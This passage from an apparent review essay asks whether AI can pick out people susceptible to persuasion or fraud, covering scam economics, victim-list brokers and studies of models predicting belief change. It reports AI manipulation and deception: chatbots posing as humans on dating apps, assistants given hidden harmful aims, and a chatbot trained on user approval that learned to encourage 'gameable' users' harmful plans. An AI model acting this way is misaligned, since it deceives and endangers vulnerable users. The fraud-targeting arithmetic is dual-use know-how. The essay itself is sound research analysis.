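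The models may also have had too little data about each person. El Fraihi and colleagues tailored each advertisement to a person's sex or age group alone. Hackenburg and Margetts used the kind of facts found in a voter database, and Simchon and colleagues used one personality trait. None of these models had a person's messages, purchases or past responses to similar appeals, which might reveal what would change that person's mind. But Simchon and colleagues and the ChatGPT experiment on consumer goods used questionnaire scores, which are usually more accurate than those an advertiser could infer from a digital footprint. Those studies may therefore overstate what personality matching would achieve in practice. The 2017 Facebook campaigns avoid this problem because they relied on digital footprints.

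### The delivery algorithm as a target selector

On Meta's platforms, an algorithm already chooses which people see a fixed message. When someone is eligible to see an advertisement, whether it appears depends on the advertiser's bid, how likely the person is to engage and the advertisement's estimated quality. Advertisers can describe the audience they want, but Meta increasingly treats those descriptions as suggestions. *Discrimination Through Optimization* (Rieke, Bogen and colleagues) examines how these choices can skew an advertisement's audience in ways the advertiser doesn't intend.

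El Fraihi and colleagues tested whether an advertisement's text affects who the algorithm shows it to. They ran each advertisement in 30 identical campaigns open to users of any age or sex in Britain. With an image and no text, 62.7% of the people reached were men. Text in a style adapted for women reduced this to 54.4%. Text that emphasised parts of the article likely to interest young adults raised the share aged 18 to 24 from 41% to 49%. Two of the three versions written for older people reduced the share of users over 55 from 14% to about 8%. Divergent delivery, the basis of the objection to the 2017 campaigns, can therefore happen even when advertisements differ only in a few lines of text.

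Personalised advertisements also tended to cost less per engagement, even though people did not consistently engage with them more. Among young adults, for example, each engagement cost €0.10 with the adapted tone and €0.13 with the general version. A language model's text can therefore help an advertiser through its effect on the platform, even if it is no more persuasive to readers.

The algorithm ranks people by how likely they are to engage, which is not always the same as how much the advertisement will change what they do. The two are nearly identical for clicks and for falling for a fake login page, but they can differ greatly for purchases and votes. A system that targets likely buyers may spend much of the budget on people who would have bought anyway.

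*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examined who received advertisements before the 2016 US presidential election. About 13,500 Americans let a program record the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the vote. The researchers identified 59,771 that discouraged people from voting, for example by calling for a boycott or giving false information. Non-white people in majority non-white counties of closely contested states received the most. One Russian campaign had used Facebook's interest categories, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr.", to reach black voters. This targeting selected people by race and likely vote rather than by how easily an advertisement would put them off voting.

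After the researchers balanced the groups on 35 characteristics, people who saw these advertisements were about 1.9% less likely to vote than those who didn't. Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection doesn't affect this comparison because people don't choose which advertisements they see. But people's past online activity affects what the platform shows them, so those who saw the advertisements may have differed from the rest in ways that the 35 characteristics missed.

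Standard tests on the platforms can't isolate how much choosing the audience adds. In an A/B test, the algorithm picks the audience for each advertisement, so the result reflects both the advertisements and the people who saw them. In its lift tests, Meta withholds all of a campaign's advertisements from a random group. This shows how much the campaign changed people's behaviour, but it still combines the effect of the message with the effect of choosing its audience. To separate the two, researchers would also have to show the same advertisement to a random sample and compare its effect there with its effect on the people the algorithm chose.

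## How do fraudsters choose victims?

The best-documented way fraudsters choose victims is by seeing who responds. They send the same message to many people, put their effort into those who reply, and return to those who have already paid. They don't need to know anything about their victims' personalities. As with fake login pages, baseline risk is hardly a problem, because almost nobody sends $20 to a fake lottery without first getting a letter about it.

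### Why an absurd email can pay

Many scam emails offer a share of a fortune that is stuck in Nigeria, although the story has been a joke for years. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why the senders don't at least choose a different country. Of the emails on a website that collects them, 51% listed Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% listed somewhere else in West Africa.

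Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. If the person becomes suspicious before paying, the scammer has wasted that work. An absurd story puts off most of the people who would have backed out later. Few people reply, but those who do are unusually likely to pay. The scammer can't observe gullibility directly, so he writes an email that gets gullible people to identify themselves.

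Suppose a scammer emails a million people and each victim eventually pays $2,000. The numbers of replies and victims below are invented.

| Opening email | Replies | Victims | Profit if each reply costs $50 to follow up | Profit if each reply costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 20 | −$10,000 | $39,000 |
| Absurd | 100 | 10 | $15,000 | $19,900 |

The absurd email loses half of the victims, but it also cuts replies by 90%. When a person has to answer each reply by hand, at a cost of $50, this turns a loss into a profit.

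Herley describes the general problem with a simple model. Let p be the chance that a person would pay if the scammer pursued them, G the net gain from a success and C the cost of a failure. Pursuing that person is worthwhile on average if

p × G > (1 − p) × C.

If 1% of people would pay and the scammer can't tell them apart from the rest, pursuing everyone is profitable only when the gain from a victim is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. A scammer with little money has to be even more careful. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer finds about one victim per 1,000 attempts, at $20 per attempt. Even if this pays well in the long run, he has a 37% chance of finding nobody in his first 1,000 attempts and ending up $20,000 in debt.

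The argument is plausible, but Herley supports it with a model and a count of emails. He has no data on how much money different openings made. Scammers may also keep using the Nigerian story because they copy one another.

### When AI makes follow-up cheap

A language model can handle the correspondence that used to take up a scammer's time. *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) predicted that this would let one person run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. It also predicted that more people would fall for them, because a subtle and flexible scammer can fool people who would dismiss an email from a supposed Nigerian prince.

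The last column of the table shows why cheap follow-up favours a plausible opening. At $1 per reply, answering the 980 people who will never pay costs the scammer only $980, and the plausible email earns almost twice as much as the absurd one. With these numbers, the plausible email is the better choice whenever a reply costs less than about $22.

Choosing victims well also matters less when follow-up costs less. In another of Herley's examples, 1% of people are potential victims, and the scammer gives everyone a score based on what he knows about them. A random potential victim scores higher than a random person who isn't one 90% of the time. The first row below gives Herley's result for the most profitable strategy when a success earns nine times what a failure costs. The other two rows apply his formula to cases where a failure costs less.

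| Cost of a failed attempt, as a share of the gain from a success | Potential victims pursued | Other people pursued |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 34% | 1.3% |
| 1/90 | 80% | 17% |
| 1/900 | 98% | 62% |

At the highest cost, pursuing everyone would lose money, so the scammer can profit only by choosing whom to pursue. At the lowest cost, pursuing everyone would be profitable, and choosing by score would add only about 3% to the profit. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of victims without being any better than existing methods at choosing them.

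Some evidence suggests that AI can do the follow-up work. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots and human "scammers" spent a week talking to 22 people who did not know the study's purpose. The chatbots passed as human and did better than the humans on some measures of trust. The comparison is imprecise because so few people took part, and it covered only the stage before a scammer asks for money. That stage matters to the economics because it is usually the longest in real romance and investment scams and can last for months.

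Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real operation on a much larger scale. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were characters played by Claude, Anthropic's language model, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Users paid to keep messaging. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. The users had partly selected themselves by installing a dating app, and the software tracked which of them had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

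Follow-up still cost money because the studio paid real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and follow users on social media. Moving stolen money also takes work that a chatbot can't easily do. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are.

### Lists of people who have paid before

Herley thought fraudsters would face a Catch-22 when victims are rare. To find these victims profitably, a fraudster needs an accurate way to rank people. But building a ranking method might take data on hundreds of victims, whom he can't find without the method. Herley expected each criminal to have only his own data, because sharing it would help his competitors.

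In American mail fraud, commercial data companies got around this problem by passing names between fraudsters. Macromark, a Connecticut firm that brokered mailing lists, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, it spent more than 11 years helping fraudulent mailers buy lists of potential victims and sell lists of their own victims to other mailers. The letters promised cash prizes or personal psychic services for a fee. Macromark admitted that its lists had led to losses of at least $9.5 million.

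Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, sold fraudsters lists of people it predicted would respond. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, the company admitted in a 2021 settlement that employees in one of its sales units did this knowingly from 2008 to 2017. The lists covered more than 30 million consumers in total. Some of the underlying data came from other fraudsters, and some came from legitimate clients, including charities, so donating to a charity could have helped put a person on a fraudster's list.

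A third company, KBM Group, agreed to pay $42 million in June 2021 over similar sales. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day* reports that KBM had sold information about millions of Americans to fraudsters, whose victims were disproportionately elderly or otherwise vulnerable.

A jury later convicted two Epsilon employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, who were sentenced in 2024 to ten and four years in prison, respectively. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) explains that clients generally had to give Epsilon information about their existing customers. Epsilon then built each client's list mainly from the customers of other companies in the same industry, and in this case some of those companies were fraudulent. After a court ordered one client to stop its astrology mailings, Lytle allegedly offered a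 potential client a list modelled on the first client's victims.

These cases show that fraudsters wanted such lists, but nobody compared the lists with names chosen at random, so we don't know how accurate they were. Some mailers may not have profited. One client stopped mailing about three months after signing up, and Lytle guessed that the first mailing had made too little money or that the client had gone to jail. But fraudsters kept buying lists from Epsilon for nearly a decade, which suggests the lists were at least somewhat useful.

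Repeat victims could account for much of a list's value. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* describes a client that bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people. The average loss was about $109, but the client defrauded more than 12,000 of these people over 20 times each, so they must have made at least 250,000 payments. The charges against Reger and Lytle include four cheques totalling $90 that one victim sent within about five weeks.

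A past payment is a more direct signal than a personality score. It shows that the letter reached the person, that she believed this kind of story, and that she had money and could send it. It may also predict her response to a related fraud. Herley suggests that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a fraudster's offer to recover the money.

### Exposure and susceptibility

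Repeated losses don't prove that someone is unusually susceptible. Suppose two people each have a 10% chance of paying whenever they get a fraudulent letter. One gets 10 letters and the other gets 200, because her name is on many lists. On average the first pays once and the second pays 20 times, though they are equally susceptible.

The same difficulty affects studies of who becomes a victim at all. For a single type of fraud,

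chance of becoming a victim = chance of being approached × chance of paying if approached.

If fraudsters approach 60% of retired people and 5% of those people pay, then 3% of retired people become victims. If they approach 15% of students and 20% of those pay, 3% of students become victims too. A survey that counted victims would show the same rate in both groups, even though the students are four times as susceptible.

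*Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied both kinds of risk factor in 934 people whom law enforcement had identified as victims of mass-marketing scams. Their average age was about 75. The study compared the number of frauds each person reported with the number of mail frauds the US Postal Inspection Service had observed in 2022 and 2023.

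People who answered calls from unknown numbers, talked to telemarketers or opened all their mail reported more frauds. These habits mainly increase exposure. None of them significantly predicted the number of observed frauds, perhaps because those included only mail fraud. Buying lottery tickets and liking financial risks predicted the number of both reported and observed frauds. People who do so may find a prize letter more tempting, but they could also end up on more mailing lists. Lonely people reported more frauds, while women and people with less social contact had more observed frauds.

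Everyone in the survey was already a victim, so these results are about who loses money repeatedly, not about what distinguishes victims from everyone else. They describe the kind of people whose names Macromark's clients were trading.

Investment and lottery fraud victims had opposite income and education profiles in the AARP survey. If a study combines the two groups, these differences can cancel out and make income and education appear unrelated to fraud.

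### A six-question test of vulnerability

Few studies have measured people's vulnerability and then waited to see who reported fraud. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues did this in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (2026), using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. The share who said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. Fraud may have become more common, but the pandemic could have caused part of the increase.

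Leguizamon and colleagues tested whether some participants' answers to six questions in 2018 predicted fraud they reported four years later. The questions covered their awareness of their finances and how vulnerable they felt about money. Total scores range from 6 to 18, and higher scores mean greater vulnerability. Each extra point multiplied the odds of fraud by 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.15). For someone with a 6% chance of becoming a victim, one more point would raise it to about 9%.

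| Vulnerability score in 2018 | People | Reported fraud in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Low (6–7) | 103 | 2 (1.9%) |
| Medium (8–9) | 105 | 5 (4.8%) |
| High (10–17) | 96 | 12 (12.5%) |

The high group was about a third of the sample but contained 12 of the 19 victims (63%). Seven out of eight people in that group still reported no fraud. A randomly chosen victim scored higher than a randomly chosen non-victim about 70% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and Herley assumed 90% in his example.

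All these figures are uncertain because the study included only 19 victims. If three of the 12 victims in the high group had scored slightly lower, the test would have caught 47% of victims instead of 63%. Age, sex, race, education and income did not predict fraud, but the study was too small to rule out large effects. Its results are compatible with women being anywhere from half to four times as likely as men to become victims. The survey also didn't ask about the type of fraud, so it could have missed opposite patterns for different types, like those in the AARP data.

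Leguizamon and colleagues left out people who reported fraud from before 2018 so that the vulnerability score came before the fraud. This was sensible, but it means the study can't show how much the prediction would have improved with knowledge of past losses, which a fraudster with a list of past victims has.

### Victims who don't say so

All these predictions depend on knowing who the victims are, but many victims don't report fraud. They may be ashamed, forget a small payment or never realise that the prize was fake. Because their two counts differed, DeLiema and colleagues conclude that self-reports are an imperfect measure of actual fraud.

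Under-reporting makes fraud look rarer than it is, and it can also create false risk factors. Suppose 10% of people who live alone and 10% of people who live with others are victims. If 80% of the victims who live alone report the fraud in a survey, but only 40% of the other victims do, the measured fraud rates will be 8% and 4%. Living alone will seem to double the risk of fraud, even though both groups are defrauded at the same rate.

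Surveys can also overcount victims. The Health and Retirement Study asked people whether they had been victims of fraud without defining the term, and Leguizamon and colleagues note that some may have counted failed attempts. Fraudsters have better data on this point because they know who sent them money.

### Why a weak test can be enough

A test too inaccurate to suit a bank can still be useful to a fraudster. Suppose 10% of people would fall for a certain fraud if targeted. A test identifies 70% of these people and correctly clears 80% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, the expected results are as follows:

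| | Test flags them | Test clears them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential victims | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 250 people the test flags (28%) are potential victims, because people who are not potential victims outnumber those who are by nine to one.

A fraudster cares mainly about raising the share of people he approaches who pay him, here from 10% to 28%. Suppose each approach costs him $15 and each victim pays $100. If he approaches 100 people at random, he spends $1,500 and takes $1,000, so he loses $500. If he approaches 100 people whom the test has flagged, he takes $2,800 and makes $1,300. He doesn't need to find every victim, and he profits even though 72 of the flagged people turn him down.

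A bank that used the same test to decide whose payments to block would block 180 customers who were in no danger and leave 30 potential victims unprotected. The blocked customers might miss rent payments or lose a purchase, and the bank would have to deal with their complaints. The test might be good enough for deciding whom to warn, since an unnecessary warning does much less harm than a blocked payment.

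If only 1% of people were potential victims, the same test would flag seven of them along with 198 others, so about 3.4% of the people it flagged would be potential victims. The fraudster would then lose money unless each approach cost less than about $3.40. By making approaches cheaper, AI could therefore make a weak test profitable for frauds that few people fall for.

### Automated selection

Criminals have begun using language models to analyse potential victims. Anthropic (2025) found that a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum had used Claude to help build profiles of each victim's interests and online behaviour from records that malware had stolen from their computers. Anthropic describes this profiling as a way to prioritise victims for later attacks.

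This is the clearest published case of a criminal using AI to help decide whom to attack, but it mostly demonstrates profiling. Anthropic gives no figures on whether the people at the top of the list were easier to defraud. A detailed profile could still help a criminal write a convincing message or find an account worth stealing, even if it didn't help rank people by susceptibility. The same investigation found a chatbot service with over 10,000 monthly users that helped romance scammers persuade victims rather than choose them, by writing messages and improving profile pictures.

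A fraudster who advertises on social media may not need his own way to select victims. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a November 2025 article in which Horwitz describes internal Meta documents. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match advertisements to each user's interests. A click therefore helps identify likely victims, as a reply to a Nigerian scam email does, but the platform does the sorting and other fraudsters can benefit too.

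Horwitz gives no figure for how many more scam advertisements these people see, or for how much more money they lose. Many people who click on a scam advertisement never pay anything, but even a weak signal could matter at Meta's scale. According to one document from December 2024, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion advertisements a day that had clear signs of fraud.

According to the documents, false alarms were also a problem for Meta, which banned advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. By contrast, the fraudster in the example above made money from a test that was right 28% of the time. Suspects below Meta's threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more. In Herley's model, a higher cost per contact makes a fraudster approach fewer people. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests of the pricing policy had reduced reports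 of scams. He also said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

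## Can language models predict who will change their mind?

A language model that has read a whole conversation can predict moderately well how much the person's opinion changed. Choosing whom to target is harder because the model must make its prediction before the conversation, and there is much less evidence on how well models can do this.

### Predicting change from a transcript

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to get advice from an AI assistant on everyday topics such as loneliness or whether to start investing. They call both their dataset and the theory of manipulation behind it PUPPET. Participants first answered questions about their background, personality and values, then rated a statement related to their topic from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Someone asking about investing,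 for instance, rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. Participants rated the statement again after exchanging five to ten messages with GPT-4o.

The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of six versions. In four versions, the assistant had a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as making the person depend on it, or meant to help them. The odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high for people whose assistant had a harmful aim. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but some rose and others fell, so the median change was close to zero.

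Shen and colleagues then gave four other copies of language models the transcript, the statement and the person's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted change is the predicted final rating minus the starting rating. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

| Model | Transcript and starting rating | With the person's profile added |
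|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 |

Even the best of these models was often far off. Guessing the average change for everyone would have produced a root-mean-square error (a measure that gives extra weight to large misses) of about 22 points. GPT-4o's error was 20 points and Llama's was 21.9.

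The profile included age, income, education, Big Five scores, moral values and life goals, but it clearly improved only DeepSeek's predictions. Profiles could still be useful for choosing targets. A profile may add little once a model has read how someone responded to the assistant, and Shen and colleagues did not test predictions from the profile alone.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulative language could tell which conversations had changed people's minds. GPT-4o scored every transcript using nine of these methods. Eight of the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the change, and the best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar mismatch between manipulative tactics and their effects. The comparison between the detectors and the four models' predictions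 is uneven, though, because the detectors had no starting rating and their scores were compared with the size of the change regardless of its direction.

### What the starting rating gives away

A person's starting rating is by itself a strong clue to how their rating will change. Someone who answers 95 has little room to go up, and may have answered so high partly because of a passing mood or a careless click. Their next answer will tend to be closer to the average even if nobody tries to influence them, a pattern called regression to the mean.

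A program that never read the conversations could exploit this. Suppose it predicts a final rating of 60 for everyone. It is then predicting a fall of 35 points for a person who starts at 95 and a rise of 40 for a person who starts at 20. If ratings are equally spread out before and after the conversation, and the two sets have a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation between the program's predicted changes and the actual changes is

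√((1 − ρ)/2).

This comes to 0.39 if ρ is 0.7 and 0.45 if ρ is 0.6, about the same as the four models achieved. Shen and colleagues did not compare the models with a forecaster who had only the starting rating, so we can't tell how much the models learned from the conversations.

The models probably learned something from the transcripts. When the assistant had the person's profile and a harmful aim, GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.54. When the assistant had the profile and a helpful aim, the four models' correlations were 0.18 to 0.34. Regression to the mean should be roughly as strong in both versions, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

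But a model may learn more from a transcript about the attempt at influence than about the person. If the assistant praises risky investments in one conversation and warns against them in another, a reader can guess which person's rating rose and which fell without knowing who is easier to persuade.

A change in someone's rating is also not a treatment effect, since the person might have moved just as far after talking to an assistant with no hidden aim. Participants were randomly assigned to assistants, so the experiment can estimate the average effect of a hidden aim. It can't fairly test how well the models' predictions rank people by susceptibility, because the models based those predictions on transcripts that the hidden aim had already shaped.

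### A test with a newer model

The four models making the predictions date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment on 115 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistant and found almost the same average shift, but this changed the persuader, not the predictors.

The closest test with newer models is *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026). It uses posts and replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their view. Chen and colleagues matched each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, then read each post with one reply and judged whether that reply had changed the poster's mind.

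GPT-5.5 did best but was right only 59% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did worst, at 54%. Guessing would give 50%. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new.

This task is harder than PUPPET in one way, because the models were given only the argument and not the person's response to it. But it tests whether models can identify persuasive messages, not persuadable people. Every post appears equally often with a successful and an unsuccessful reply, so a model that could perfectly identify open-minded posters, but do nothing else, would be right only half the time.

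### People who moved and people who didn't

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how people differ. Its platform, PersuasionTrace, asks people to rate their belief after every message instead of only at the start and end. In one part of the research, 84 Americans talked with GPT-5 about the claim that social media are making people stupid. The model argued for the claim if a person's starting rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise.

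A clustering method called k-means sorted the participants into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved by an average of 4 points in the direction GPT-5 was steering them. The 40 people in the other moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back.

The results don't show that people come in two types, because k-means always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and here that number was two. If people's movements followed a single bell curve with an average of 23 points and a standard deviation of 25, cutting it down the middle would give two halves with averages of 3 and 43 points, almost the same as the reported groups. The results do suggest that people's movements varied widely.

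People who agreed more strongly with the claim at the start were more likely to be among those who moved a lot, and a selector could learn someone's starting belief before making contact. This may be partly because they had further to fall. Someone who starts at 95 can fall by 95 points, but someone who starts at 55 can fall by only 55. Regression to the mean would also push high ratings down.

The group whose views changed more had also received more emotional messages. GPT-5 wrote its messages in response to what people said, so the messages may have become more emotional when people were already changing their minds. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as provisional.

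### Rehearsing on simulated people

A simulated participant is a language model that plays a human subject in an experiment. If simulated participants responded as real people do, a fraudster could create one for each person on a list, test a message on them, and contact only the people whose simulations responded as the fraudster wanted.

Moore and colleagues found that ordinary simulations were far too easy to persuade. They compared GPT-5's arguments with a program that just repeated that the claim was true or false, and on average the repetition moved the simulated participants further. In one case, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments moved the simulated participant's belief from 2.7% to 3%, while repetition for the same side moved it from 2.7% to 92%. The researchers did not try repetition on people, but it is hard to believe that it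 would beat GPT-5's arguments.

They also built a more elaborate simulation that tracks several related beliefs. After each message, it adjusts the probability of each belief according to the message's arguments, and a language model then writes the reply. Repetition shifted this version's beliefs less than real arguments did. A language model judge rated how humanlike the conversations were, giving this version 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for conversations with real people and about 64 for the ordinary simulations.

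A simulation can seem human without matching a particular person. Moore and colleagues started each simulation with a real participant's beliefs and compared its result with that participant's. The elaborate version had an average error of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary ones had errors of about 0.145. Predicting from the results of other people who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151, so none of the simulations was much better than that.

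### Copies of named individuals

A model might do better with more information about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 people's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The model then answered new questions as each person's "digital twin". Across 19 studies, the researchers compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

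The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20. Twins based only on demographic information reached 0.145, so adding hundreds of answers helped only a little. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached 0.23. If someone ranked people by these predictions, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that the top tenth would average only about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean.

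Accuracy varied greatly between questions. When people were asked how little control they felt they had, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.56 with the full set of answers and 0.11 with demographics alone, but the average distance between them hardly changed. Correlation matters more for selecting targets, because that only requires ranking people in the right order.

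An earlier study of digital twins based on two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations. According to Peng and colleagues, it calculated them across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. A twin can score well on that measure by giving popular answers. If nearly everyone likes parks and dislikes traffic, a model that predicts those answers for everyone will match almost any individual, but its predictions won't distinguish one person from another.

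The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. That could be a serious weakness in a tool for finding victims, because a fraudster may be looking for the few people who would respond unusually.

Models predict a person's opinion better when they know some of the person's other opinions. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements, with five possible answers to each. Given a person's answers to three or eight of the statements, GPT-4o predicted their exact answer to another 40% to 45% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and statistical models trained on the same survey were right 44% to 50% of the time. GPT-4o did nearly as well when the statements were on very different subjects. It can make a reasonable guess at what someone already thinks, which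 is useful for finding supporters or opponents but doesn't show who would change sides.

### From answers to effects

A model can predict people's answers well and still mispredict how much a message will change them. Suppose its predictions are 20 points too high for everyone, with or without the message. The errors cancel out, and the estimated effect of the message is correct. If its predictions are 5 points too high, but only for people who saw the message, the estimated effect is 5 points too high.

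*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three small, older models on data from a climate change experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models received real participants' profiles and, where relevant, the text of one of 11 attempts to influence them. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions trained on real answers. But their estimates of average treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

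Giving the models six real answers from similar people made their predictions of individual answers more accurate but, in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, made their estimates of the effects less accurate. Li and Ji studied average effects, but the same danger applies to choosing targets. A developer who judged improvements to a model by how well it imitated people could make it worse at predicting whom a message would influence.

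*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could predict which kinds of people respond more. GPT-4o simulated the real participants in three experiments on foreign policy. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when they read about lives lost instead of lives saved. When participants decided alone, the simulations matched the real results on which of the three average effects were statistically significant, and in which direction.

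The researchers then examined 108 combinations of an experiment and a personal characteristic to see whether the characteristic changed the experiment's effect. GPT-4o's results agreed with the human results in 91 of them, or 84%, and in all 91 neither showed a significant difference. GPT-4o missed all six differences in the human data and produced 11 that the human data did not show. A program that always answered "no difference" would have been right 102 times, or 94%.

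The human data may contain almost no real differences for the models to predict, which could explain what looks like a clear failure. With 108 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant differences, so the six in the human data could be flukes. A fair test needs an experiment in which some people clearly respond more than others.

### Choosing before contact

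To choose targets, a model has to predict how the effect of an influence attempt differs between people, using only what is known before contact. Each of these studies leaves out at least one part of that task.

| Study | What the models predicted | Only information from before contact? | Differences between people? | Effects measured against a randomised comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Change in a rating | No | Yes | No |
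| Chen and colleagues | Whether a reply changed a view | Yes | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers to new questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ma and Powell | Existing opinions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li and Ji | Average effects | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Which groups respond more | Yes | Between groups | Yes |

None of the six studies had a model rank individuals by how much a fixed message would change them and then checked the ranking in a randomised trial. Zhu and colleagues came closest, but they used one older model, and their experiments may have offered little to predict. The weak results on related tasks give reason to doubt that the models tested could rank people well in this way, but they don't settle the question, especially for newer models.

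*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) scores such predictions by estimating how many people's data an ordinary statistical model would need to predict as well as the language model. Given short profiles of Americans, the language model predicted hourly wages as well as a statistical model trained on about 20 people, and home ownership as well as one trained on about 600. The paper explains how to extend the method to conditional average treatment effects (the average effect of an intervention on people with given characteristics), but applies it only to ordinary facts and habits such as these.

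## Do language models treat vulnerable people differently?

A language model can treat vulnerable people worse without accurately predicting who is susceptible to influence. It may only need to detect that someone sounds gullible, anxious or short of money. Researchers have found models treating such people worse after training that rewards them for pleasing users, and when a business gives them something to sell. These studies measure what models tend to do (propensity), whereas the studies of predicting belief change measured what models can do (capability).

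### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to win its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users.
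2. Another language model, playing the users, rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth as "thumbs down".
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write replies like those in the second.

In one set of conversations, simulated users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, as they might to a therapist. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

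The researchers then changed the users so that only a minority, whom they call "gameable", rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred honest advice. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies and behaved well with almost everyone else.

Nobody instructed the chatbot to target these people. Gameable users rated harmful replies higher and everyone else rated them lower, so the chatbot could get the best ratings only by telling the two groups apart. In effect, it learned which users' ratings a harmful reply would raise, which is a treatment effect on ratings rather than on users' later behavior.

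In the main experiment, the chatbot could use notes about each user to tell the groups apart. The notes, like those a commercial chatbot might keep from earlier conversations, described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. In a follow-up where half of the users were gameable, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster from these notes than from the descriptions of character. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first. Training can therefore produce this targeting from any cue that correlates with approval, even one unrelated to vulnerability.

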